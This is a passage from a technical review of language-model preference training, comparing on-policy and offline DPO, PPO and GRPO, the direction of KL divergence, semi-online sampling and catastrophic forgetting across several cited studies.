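On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, supervised training raised the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, even though it trained only on the preferred ones. DPO opened a wider gap between the two than supervised training did. With DPO, the preferred responses became less likely on AlpacaFarm but more likely on UltraFeedback.

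### On-policy DPO and PPO

If on-policy sampling and negative gradients are complementary, on-policy DPO should beat both offline DPO and online methods without a negative gradient. The table gives results at convergence. The bandit results are from the version where token 70 is the best choice, and the contrastive runs there used IPO instead of DPO.

| Method | Bandit, reward | Min Length, final length | Skew Length, final length |
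|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Online RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On-policy DPO came first or tied for first on every task. On-policy sampling improved the final result on Skew Length. On Min Length, it only cut the training time, from 1.3 hours to 0.4, and the final length was the same as with offline DPO.

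But the grid does not explain PPO's results. PPO has both on-policy sampling and a negative gradient, yet offline DPO had shorter average lengths on both language-model tasks. The averages are uncertain, with a reported spread of 25.4 around PPO's 20.5 on Min Length and 14.0 around offline DPO's 11.8 on Skew Length. Even so, the table does not support the idea that on-policy sampling is enough to beat DPO.

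Tajwar and colleagues think that DPO's loss gives a stronger and less noisy signal than PPO's from the same batch, but they don't predict that on-policy DPO will always do better. The settings may also matter, because PPO used an adaptive KL penalty that started at 0.2, while DPO was tried with β values from 0.01 to 0.5. The methods therefore had different targets, and a strong penalty could have kept PPO from reaching very short responses.

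### When the best responses are unlikely

In these experiments, fresh samples and a negative gradient both help when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. The benefits shrink as the reward peak moves toward responses that the reference policy already favours, and they almost disappear on Mode Length.

Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference training to resemble the harder case. They cite evidence that preference labels favour responses much longer than those in typical human-written data, and therefore longer than a reference policy trained on that data would tend to write. Their AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback results fit this expectation, but neither experiment includes a contrasting reward that favours what the model already does, so the evidence for the condition itself comes from the bandit and length tasks.

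Later work also finds that the value of a model's own responses varies. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model gained less from DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model's responses than on its own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that on-policy data were three times as effective as static data for Llama 3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. Overlapping peaks could explain a small benefit from on-policy data, but not a loss as large as Zephyr's.

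The tasks with distant rewards also each have a single reward peak. The bandit's best response is token 70 repeated ten times, and the best response on Min Length is an empty one. A method therefore never has to choose between covering several good kinds of response and committing to one. Success on these tasks shows that a method can reach a distant peak, but it is no evidence of mode-seeking in the sense of picking some peaks and neglecting others. On Mode Length, many different responses are equally good, but the experiment measured only their length, not their variety.

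### One gradient step in each direction

The theoretical part of the paper does consider several good responses at once. It gives every response its own adjustable score, or logit, and makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Such a policy can match any target that gives every response a nonzero probability, so the analysis is about how the policy reaches the target.

Take one step of gradient descent with learning rate η. Up to a constant that is the same for all responses, the change in log π(y) is

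forward KL: η × [ q(y) − π(y) ],

reverse KL: η × π(y) × [ log(q(y)/π(y)) + KL(π ‖ q) ].

These are Lemma 6.4 in the paper. Ji and colleagues' two losses act on the shares of K responses in the same way, apart from the factor τ.

Suppose there are three responses, with probabilities (0.20, 0.05, 0.75) under the policy and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) under the target. The first two responses are equally good, and the policy makes the third far too likely. The reverse KL between the policy and the target is 1.24. For the first response, the reverse-KL formula gives 0.20 × (log 2.25 + 1.24), or 0.41. The table shows the changes for all three responses as multiples of η, before normalization, and the probabilities after one and five steps at η = 1.

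| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Target | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Forward KL, change | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.65 |
| Reverse KL, change | 0.41 | 0.17 | −0.58 |
| Forward KL, after one step | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Reverse KL, after one step | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Forward KL, after five steps | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Reverse KL, after five steps | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

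Forward KL boosts response 2 more, since it is further below its target. Reverse KL boosts response 1 more, because the factor π(y) gives more weight to the response that is already more likely. After five steps of reverse KL, response 1 is well past its target while response 2 is still at 0.19. Both directions reach the target with enough steps, so the difference is temporary, but training often stops early.

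This extends the usual argument about KL direction to policies that can represent the target exactly. Such a policy can still favour one of two equally good responses for a while.

Tajwar and colleagues conclude more broadly that reverse KL moves probability to good responses faster. The example does not support this. The two good responses together have about 46% of the probability after one step in both directions, and 79% or 80% after five steps, depending on the direction. Reverse KL divides the gain between them less evenly.

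Their Theorem 6.5 includes a case where reverse KL separates two responses faster than forward KL. The policy gives both responses the same probability, and the target prefers one of them. The proof requires the policy's probability for each response to exceed a threshold that lies between their two target probabilities. Below that threshold, forward KL separates them faster. For example, with a policy probability of 0.05 for each and target probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, forward KL changes their log odds by 0.30η and reverse KL by only 0.05η.

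This result fits the theory poorly, because the experiments found the largest benefits where good responses start out rare, and the exact gradient of reverse KL is the slower of the two in that case.

A likelier explanation is the set of responses each method learns from. The forward-KL formula uses the target probability of every response, whereas an offline supervised method learns only from the responses in its data. If the reference policy almost never generates the best response, that response will probably be missing from the data. An online method can approach it in stages. In the bandit, the policy can learn to favour token 30 over token 15, which makes token 40 more likely to appear in the next batch.

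### Two meanings of "mode-seeking"

To unify the experiments, Tajwar and colleagues sort the methods into mode-seeking and mode-covering. In Lemma 6.1, they state that online reinforcement learning and online weighted training minimize reverse KL. For reinforcement learning with the standard KL penalty, this is the familiar identity. For online RWR, they assume in the proof that the method maximizes J. But the RWR loss has no KL penalty, and its average update raises E_π[exp(r/β)], which is highest when all the probability is on the best response.

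Lemma 6.3 covers offline weighted training, which minimizes the forward KL from the reference policy reweighted by F, a distribution proportional to π₀(y)F(y). This distribution equals the target policy only when F = exp(r/β), as in RWR. Training on the best of N responses fits a different distribution.

Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive methods such as DPO do not minimize reverse KL, so they give a separate argument for these methods. They argue that the probability taken from a rejected response goes mostly to the responses that are already most likely. They offer Lemma 6.2 in support, but it concerns the gap log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) rather than where the probability goes. It states that for any model, there is some data set on which training with a negative gradient leaves this gap at least as wide as training without one.

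The proof is short. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l). To first order, a negative gradient of strength c changes the gap after one step by an extra

ηc × ( g_l·g_l − g_l·g_w ).

If y_l is sampled from the policy, g_l·g_w averages to zero, while g_l·g_l is never negative. The expression therefore cannot be negative for every y_l, so at least one suitable rejected response exists. The proof then extends this to later steps by treating the two runs' gradients as equal, although their weights differ by then. It therefore establishes the result only for one step from a shared starting point.

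The lemma shows that a suitable data set exists, but not that ordinary preference data are suitable. A wider gap between two responses also does not mean that the policy is concentrating on its mode. For instance, suppose the data in the three-response example contain one pair, with response 2 preferred and response 3 rejected. When every response has its own logit, the two parts of DPO's update change the logits as follows, up to a common factor.

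| Part of the update | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the preferred response | −0.20 | 0.95 | −0.75 |
| Lower the rejected response | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Both together | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The second row shows the effect that Tajwar and colleagues describe. Lowering response 3 raises response 1 four times as much as response 2, because response 1 is four times as likely. But DPO weights both parts equally, so the first part cancels this effect exactly. The gap between responses 2 and 3 widens by 2.00, compared with 1.70 without the negative part, as the lemma requires. Response 2 also gains on response 1, which moves the policy toward the good response to which it had given low probability.

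If response 1 were instead preferred to response 3, the update would favour the likelier of the two good responses. Pairs drawn from this policy would match response 3 with response 1 four times as often as with response 2, and so would initially raise response 1 four times as much. In this example, the preference for the likelier response comes from the sampling, not the form of the loss. Real networks share weights between responses, so the cancellation may not be exact, but the negative gradient alone does not justify the label "mode-seeking".

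Ji and colleagues reach the opposite label with a different definition.

| | Ji and colleagues | Tajwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mode-seeking refers to | Where the policy ends up | How probability moves during training |
| It matters when | The policy cannot represent the target | Training has not yet converged |
| They compare DPO with | Reverse-KL methods such as EXO | Supervised training on good responses |
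| They call DPO | Mean-seeking | Mode-seeking |
| Their proof covers | The limit of many responses per prompt | The existence of a data set that widens the gap |

Both labels can be right, because DPO could concentrate probability faster than supervised training and still end up more spread out than a reverse-KL method. Neither proof establishes this for ordinary DPO, with two responses per prompt and real data.

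In a later study, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked positive and negative gradients through whole training runs. They warn that the effect of a single negative step may not last once other parts of the loss also affect the model. They took responses from the final model and, at each earlier checkpoint, used gradients to estimate whether each part of the update made those responses more or less likely.

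The DPO experiment used Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback. On prompts like those in training, the positive part of the gradient contributed most to moving the model toward its final responses. On prompts from another data set, the positive part contributed more at first, and the two parts later swapped roles. Removing the negative part early in training lowered the win rate, even though that part was then pushing the model away from its final responses.

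In PPO, the positive part of the gradient moved the model toward its final responses throughout training, and the negative part pushed it away slightly more strongly. GRPO showed a similar opposition on a tool-use task. The final responses were generated by picking the most likely token at each position, so they should lie near the peaks of the trained policy. PPO's negative gradient therefore opposed concentration on those peaks, which the researchers interpret as maintaining exploration. Some opposition is expected because PPO trains on the policy's own samples, and making any of them less likely tends to make similar responses less likely too. But if making poor responses less likely mainly raised the probability of responses the policy already favoured, the negative gradient should have pushed toward the final responses.

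## The same loss trained on offline, semi-online and online responses

Researchers can test the effect of the response source more directly by keeping the loss the same. If DPO with the same loss works better on a model's latest responses than on old ones, a KL direction built into the loss cannot explain the difference.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step, a small PaLM 2 model wrote two responses, a larger PaLM 2 model picked the better one, and the usual DPO loss updated the small model. Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8% of the time, with the rest tied. Online DPO also won by 59% to 20% on helpful dialogue and by 60% to 4% on harmless dialogue. The online versions of IPO and of SLiC, a similar method with a different loss, also beat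 their offline versions by wide margins.

However, the labels also differed, because humans labelled the offline pairs and a large language model labelled the online ones. In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO's 58% of the time and ordinary RLHF's only 6% of the time, although RLHF also trains on the model's own responses. On-policy sampling therefore cannot account for all of online DPO's success in this study.

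### How the source of the responses changes the update

Keeping the loss fixed does not quite keep the KL divergence fixed, because the forward-KL theorem assumes that the responses come from the reference policy. Let g(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the reward minus the implicit reward. Suppose both responses in each pair are independent samples from a source μ, the labels follow Bradley–Terry, and the rewards and margins are small. The average gradient of the DPO loss is then

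∇L_DPO ≈ −(β/2) Cov_μ( g(y), ∇log π(y) ),

where Cov_μ is the covariance over responses from μ. If μ is the current policy, ∇log π(y) averages to zero, and the covariance equals the gradient of J, the RLHF objective. This gives

∇L_DPO ≈ −(β/2) ∇J(π) = (β²/2) ∇KL(π ‖ q).

On average, online DPO moves the policy in about the same direction as REINFORCE with a KL penalty, so it reduces the reverse KL. With offline responses, the same loss weights errors by how often the data source produces a response, not how often the policy does.

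For IPO, the online identity holds exactly, with the reward replaced by the probability that a response beats another one from the current policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves a related equivalence between IPO and Nash mirror descent, an online method that treats preference training as a game between policies.

Sampling from the policy gives DPO a reverse-KL update, so on-policy sampling and reverse KL are partly the same explanation. A gap between online and offline DPO therefore cannot show which of the two matters. DAR fits a target by forward KL but trains on the policy's own responses, and its success suggests that the sampling matters more.

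### An online run and its offline replay

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, largely removed the labelling problem. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement, and used it to relabel four data sets: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained offline IPO directly on these pairs. For online IPO, they trained a smaller proxy preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new responses from the current policy. Both methods therefore relied on the same golden labels for all their preference information.

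The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues used the golden model to judge each policy's responses against those of a fixed opponent, which they had trained online with direct access to the golden model. They compared policies at equal KL(π ‖ π₀), meaning at the same distance from the starting model.

Online IPO generally won more often at the same distance, and its peak win rate was higher on all four data sets. The paper shows these win rates only in plots, where the gap is wider for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two data sets. Past a certain distance, both methods got worse as they overfitted to the proxy or the fixed data. Offline IPO had the advantage of more tuning, since its results pool runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. Online IPO used a single setting, which earlier work had tuned for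 summarization.

One possible reason for the gap is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from an online run, including the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them. When the batches stay in their original order, this offline run is mathematically the same as the online one, because both start from the same weights and apply the same updates to the same examples. In practice, the training statistics matched to within about 0.1% for most of the run, and the final policies performed similarly.

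A fixed data set can therefore do as well as online sampling if each batch matches the policy that trains on it. Shuffling the recording breaks this match but keeps the same prompts, responses and labels. The shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online run. The proxy labelled both versions of the recording, so its labels cannot explain the difference between them.

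Performance held steady when the order of the responses was lightly shuffled and fell only when the shuffling was more extensive. Shuffling gives the early policy responses that it would not yet write and the late policy responses that it would no longer write, and the experiment does not show which of these caused the drop.

### Better responses and larger contrasts

Another possibility is that the original responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues built new offline data sets from responses the online policy had generated at different stages of training, and labelled them with the golden model.

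| Source of the two responses | Close to the starting policy | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| The original data | Both | Hard to beat |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | One | About as good, depending on the data set |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Neither | Worse, despite the contrast between them |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, for both | Neither | Slightly better than the starting policy |

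Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting policy on all the responses in the original data, both preferred and rejected, so their offline runs began with nearly on-policy data. The gap might be wider when the pairs come from unrelated models.

The bottom row is surprising because the policy that wrote those responses had a much higher win rate than any policy trained on them offline. If the data cover every response, offline IPO has the optimum

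π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( p(y beats μ)/β ),

where μ is the policy that wrote the data and p is the probability that y beats one of its responses. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a prediction that the trained policy should improve on μ. That is too strong, because the penalty pulls toward the starting policy, not toward μ. If the online run had converged with the same β and labels, the optimum would be μ itself. But even matching μ would have been much better than the actual result. The likely reason for the failure, according to Tang and colleagues, is that μ produces only a small part of the possible responses.

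*OffSeeker* (2026) describes a practical way to start offline training with responses close to the policy. A fine-tuned research agent makes several attempts at each task, and DPO then trains it on about 21,000 pairs made from its best two and worst two attempts. The agent makes no new attempts during DPO training.

### Good classifiers, poor writers

The policy can also be used as a classifier that predicts the response with the higher implicit reward will win. If offline policies are worse classifiers than a separate preference model, that might explain why they generate worse responses.

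The proxy was more accurate, classifying about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, compared with a peak of about 70% for offline policies. But online policies classified slightly under 50% of the original pairs correctly, no better than chance, and still wrote better responses than offline policies. Among offline policies, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation.

Offline training raised accuracy even though it made the preferred responses less likely. Their probability fell in every run, most sharply in the offline runs, where the probability of the rejected responses fell even more. Online training uses a changing set of responses, so a policy can keep improving its output without learning to rank a fixed set.

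None of the policies could rank pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance. An optimal policy would rank them perfectly if the golden model ranked all responses consistently. Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal, which is when the direction of the KL divergence could matter.

### Without the negative gradient

The gap might also come from the negative gradient in the contrastive loss. Tang and colleagues therefore tried the Best-of-2 loss, which fine-tunes only on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on most of the data sets they tested. On Chatbot Arena there was little difference, and offline training did slightly better at large distances from the starting policy. But training on shuffled online data now worked about as well as the online run. With this loss, the range of responses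 seems to explain the gap, and their order no longer matters much.

This suggests that on-policy sampling matters more when the loss includes a negative gradient. Fine-tuning on a good response can help even if the policy would not write it yet. But lowering the probability of a response the policy already never writes does little to improve its output, and much of the training with a contrastive loss can go toward such responses. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and a negative gradient worked best together, and the shuffling result may explain why.

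Larger policies narrowed the gap between offline and online training but did not close it. Tang and colleagues compared policies with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy for each. On two of three data sets, the shuffled run came much closer to the online one as the policy grew. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. The order of the data may therefore matter less for today's larger models, while the range of responses still matters.

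These experiments did not include PPO. The omission is less serious because online IPO's average update is a policy gradient with a KL penalty, but PPO's clipping and learned baseline could still change the result. The models came from T5X, a family that was already dated in 2024, and their responses were at most 128 tokens long. The evaluation used prompts from the training sets, so it did not test how well the policies generalize.

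### Semi-online training

Online training is slow because it has to pause after every update while the model generates new responses. Semi-online training refreshes the responses only at intervals. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the interval s, the number of updates before the latest weights are copied to the generator, the model that produces the responses. Online training has s = 1. Offline training never updates the generator, so all its responses come from the starting model.

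The experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two kinds of task and used GRPO as the reinforcement-learning comparison. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair contained a correct and an incorrect response. For instruction following, a reward model scored responses to 1,000 prompts from real users, and each DPO pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. The labelling method was the same for every interval.

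The table shows accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. A dash means that Lanchantin and colleagues do not report that combination.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
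| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and about a quarter on AlpacaEval. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates was enough to match online DPO in mathematics. For instruction following, s = 5 and s = 10 were close to online DPO on AlpacaEval. The low Arena-Hard score at s = 10 may depend on the judge, because an older version of GPT-4 scored s = 10 and s = 1 nearly the same.

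GRPO and online DPO also scored similarly, with GRPO ahead on Arena-Hard and online DPO ahead on AlpacaEval. The loss therefore made much less difference than the source of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues combined the two losses in mathematics and found no substantial change.

Average next-token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell sharply in the online and semi-online mathematics runs with both DPO and GRPO. If DPO's loss were mode-covering wherever the responses came from, online DPO should have kept more variety than GRPO. Measured entropy did not fall in the offline run, but Lanchantin and colleagues computed it on responses from the generator, which in that run was still the starting model. They note that offline DPO might have reduced entropy too.

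Part of the semi-online gain may come from updating the reference policy. In some DPO runs the reference policy stayed fixed, while in others it changed along with the generator, so the target policy changed too. In online mathematics training, keeping it fixed made responses more likely to collapse to very short ones, with lower rewards.

### How fresh the samples must be

Strict on-policy sampling looks unnecessary in these experiments, but how stale the responses can be depends on the task. Training with s = 100 worked well in mathematics, but Lanchantin and colleagues found it too unstable for instruction following with their settings. One difference is that the instruction data had only 1,000 prompts, far fewer than the mathematics data. Because 32 updates covered all of them, at s = 100 the model would have trained on each prompt about three times before the responses came from a newer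 version.

The loss also affects how well training tolerates out-of-date samples. *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) tested training a model while another copy of it writes responses, so the samples are always slightly out of date. Performance generally fell as the samples got older. Online DPO was the most robust of the losses tested, and larger policies tolerated old samples better.

Policy-gradient methods often correct for old samples by weighting each response by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The older the sample, the more extreme these weights can become. If one response in a batch of 64 has a weight of 64 and the others have a weight of 1, the batch's effective sample size is only about four equally weighted responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a fall in effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates.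 Its method lowers the learning rate when this happens and uses a baseline designed for old samples. Training remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old. DPO's loss contains no such weights, which may be one reason it works well with old samples.

Other losses also work with older samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code with far fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports high accuracy even with very delayed samples, and better speed and performance than online DPO. These results weaken the case for generating new responses after every update. They are not evidence for training on a fixed set of responses, because the samples still come from earlier versions of the model as it trains.

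### When other models' responses work better

A model's own responses can also be worse training data than other models' responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares DPO on responses from UltraFeedback, which come from other models, with DPO on the model's own responses. Both used the same prompts, and a preference model called PairRM labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of training. The last column shows how often, before that round, PairRM preferred the model's own response to one from UltraFeedback.

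| Model | Before | After UltraFeedback pairs | After its own pairs | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Zephyr, after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66% |
| Zephyr, after a round on its own pairs | 13.7 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
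| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

In six of the seven rows, the source PairRM preferred provided the better training data. (The paper's formula for this score has its two counts swapped, but its algorithm and conclusions imply the reading used here.) A weak model gains little from training on pairs of its own poor responses. After a round of training on better responses, its own become useful. Zephyr's best training sequence was UltraFeedback followed by its own pairs. The results for the weakest models are less reliable because their scores are so low that small absolute differences decide the comparison.

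The paper's explanation is that models first need varied data to learn what good responses look like, then high-quality data to refine them. To support this, it reports training Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses did and less than half as much as UltraFeedback did. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 8.6 points from Llama 3's responses and 12.5 from its own.

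Llama's responses were off-policy for Zephyr, but training on them produced about two-thirds of the on-policy gain in the second round. Without the length correction, the two sources gave almost the same win rate. Response quality therefore explains some of the advantage of on-policy pairs over static ones. The role of variety is less certain, because responses from several models may also differ more in quality, which makes each pair more informative.

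This does not contradict the experiments of Tang and colleagues or of Lanchantin and colleagues, which showed that a model does better when its training responses come from recent versions of itself. The Zephyr experiments tested where the responses for a whole round should come from, and even the on-policy pairs stayed fixed while the policy changed during the round.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred response matters most. They scored several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the worst response was always the rejected one, replacing a low-scoring preferred response with the best one raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. The score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 when they kept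 the best response as the preferred one and changed the rejected one.

They then replaced some of the rejected responses with the model's own. Where the preferred responses were good, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with 10% on-policy data and 39.2 with 20%. Where the preferred responses were poor, it rose from 25.8 to only 27.7 with 10% and 27.4 with 20%. In this setup, on-policy data helped mainly when the model also had good responses to learn from.

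Pan and colleagues also tested a version of online DPO in which only the rejected response comes from the current policy. They prove that for small β this is nearly the same as fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a weak KL penalty. The weight σ(−m) stays close to one half, and ∇log π(y_l) averages to zero because the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the policy, so the negative gradient almost disappears. This version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for plain fine-tuning on the same preferred responses.

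This result does not apply to ordinary online DPO, where the policy generates both responses. A labeller then rejects the worse one, so the rejected responses are not a random sample and their gradients do not average to zero. The policy can also surpass the best response in the original data, because its preferred responses get better as the policy improves. Pan and colleagues held the preferred responses fixed, so their policy could not improve in this way.

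*CroCo* takes the opposite view. Its 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses, but gained at most 1.7 points when trained on a smaller model's. The paper attributes this difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But the smaller model's responses may have been worse in some settings, and the Zephyr results show that a difference in quality can reverse the outcome.

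Online DPO also depends on a labeller that can judge the new responses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model, trained on an offline set of human preferences, to label the policy's responses during online DPO. The results were substantially worse than with a dedicated reward model. The paper attributes this to the policy's responses becoming less and less like the labeller's training data, which made the labels less reliable.

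## Which ingredient limits forgetting: the model's own samples or negative examples

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers can use forgetting as a second outcome to test the rival explanations. If the negative gradient protects old abilities, an offline method that pushes down bad responses should cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. If on-policy sampling protects them, only methods that train on the model's own responses should cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. And if forward KL preserves every mode, supervised fine-tuning should cause the least forgetting.

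The evidence went against the prediction about forward KL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores barely changed under GRPO but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

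### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. The best one they found was

D = E_x[ KL(π₀ ‖ π) ],

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the trained model, and the average runs over prompts x from the new task. They call this forward KL, but it compares the policy with its starting point, not with the target.

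The main test used an image classifier small enough to train to convergence. The network first learned to tell even digits from odd ones and, at the same time, to recognize items of clothing, with a few hundred images for each task. It then trained further on the digit task alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many policies could score perfectly. A quadratic curve in D explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL(π ‖ π₀) explained 93%, and no measure of change in the weights explained more than 58%. In the language models, D explained 71%.

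The same task shows that a fixed data set can protect old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting model and sampled labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a finished reinforcement-learning model matched that model's trade-off. On-policy sampling may therefore help only because it tends to keep D small.

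### Four methods in a grid

To separate on-policy sampling from negative examples, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting, small D | GRPO: little forgetting, small D |
| Offline | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting, larger D | SimPO: more forgetting, larger D |

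1–0 Reinforce gives the model's correct responses a weight of 1 and its incorrect ones a weight of 0, so it never directly lowers the probability of a response. SimPO used the supervised data as preferred responses and another model's incorrect answers as rejected ones. Lambert concludes that on-policy data "fully accounts for the difference", which is a strong conclusion to base on one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

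The on-policy row's result was almost inevitable. A baseline doesn't change the average update, so GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce differ mainly in the scale and noise of their updates. Only the offline row really tests negative examples, and they did not help there. But that row used SimPO, and the result may not apply to DPO. SimPO has no reference policy, so its loss doesn't keep the model near its starting point, and in this experiment neither response in a pair came from the model being trained.

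### Why on-policy updates stay nearby

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why on-policy training should keep the policy close to its start, even without a KL penalty. Let V be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, and let π_S be the policy restricted to correct responses, so that π_S(y) = π(y)/V for a correct y and 0 otherwise. With rewards of 1 and 0, the policy gradient is

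∇V = V × Σ_y π_S(y) ∇log π(y).

Apart from the factor V, this is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own correct responses. For any distribution q that gives only correct responses,

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π_S) − log V,

which is lowest when q = π_S. Each update therefore moves the policy toward the nearest distribution that is always correct, and the next update recomputes that distribution from the new policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL(π ‖ π₀).

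The proof's conditions are demanding. The policies must form an exponential family, which a neural network's policies generally do not, and the family must contain an always-correct policy. Every response must also keep some probability, so a policy could become always correct only in the limit. Each round must fit the policy to π_S almost completely, whereas ordinary training takes one small step and samples again.

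That last condition matters even in a simple case. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each of three responses and starts with probabilities (0.40, 0.10, 0.50), where the first two responses are correct. The nearest always-correct policy is (0.80, 0.20, 0), which keeps the 4-to-1 odds between the correct responses. Small policy-gradient steps favour the likelier one, and at 99% accuracy the policy is (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), with odds of about 30 to 1. Its KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the nearest policy of equal accuracy. Supervised training on data that always used the second response could produce (0.005, 0.985, 0.01), with a KL of 2.19. On-policy training therefore tends to find a nearby solution, but not necessarily the nearest one.

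*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear classifier. Even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if they reflect arbitrary preferences among correct answers, because fitting those preferences can shift the boundary between correct and incorrect answers.

Fitting the policy to π_S minimizes KL(π_S ‖ π), the same direction as in supervised fine-tuning. In this argument, the protection against forgetting comes from sampling new data from the current policy.

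### A mixture of old and new knowledge

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters forgot less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They explain the result by the direction of the KL divergence, using a target distribution with two peaks. The peak centred at −3 has 75% of the probability and represents old knowledge, while the peak centred at 3.5 represents the new task.

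In the first experiment, the policy had a single peak, which started over the old knowledge. By the time the policy's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. This matches the usual view that forward KL protects old knowledge better.

When the policy had two peaks, one near the old knowledge and one at 0.5, the order reversed and reverse KL caused less forgetting. Forward KL stretched the second peak toward the new task and then drew probability away from the old peak, whose overlap fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the old peak largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peaked policy.

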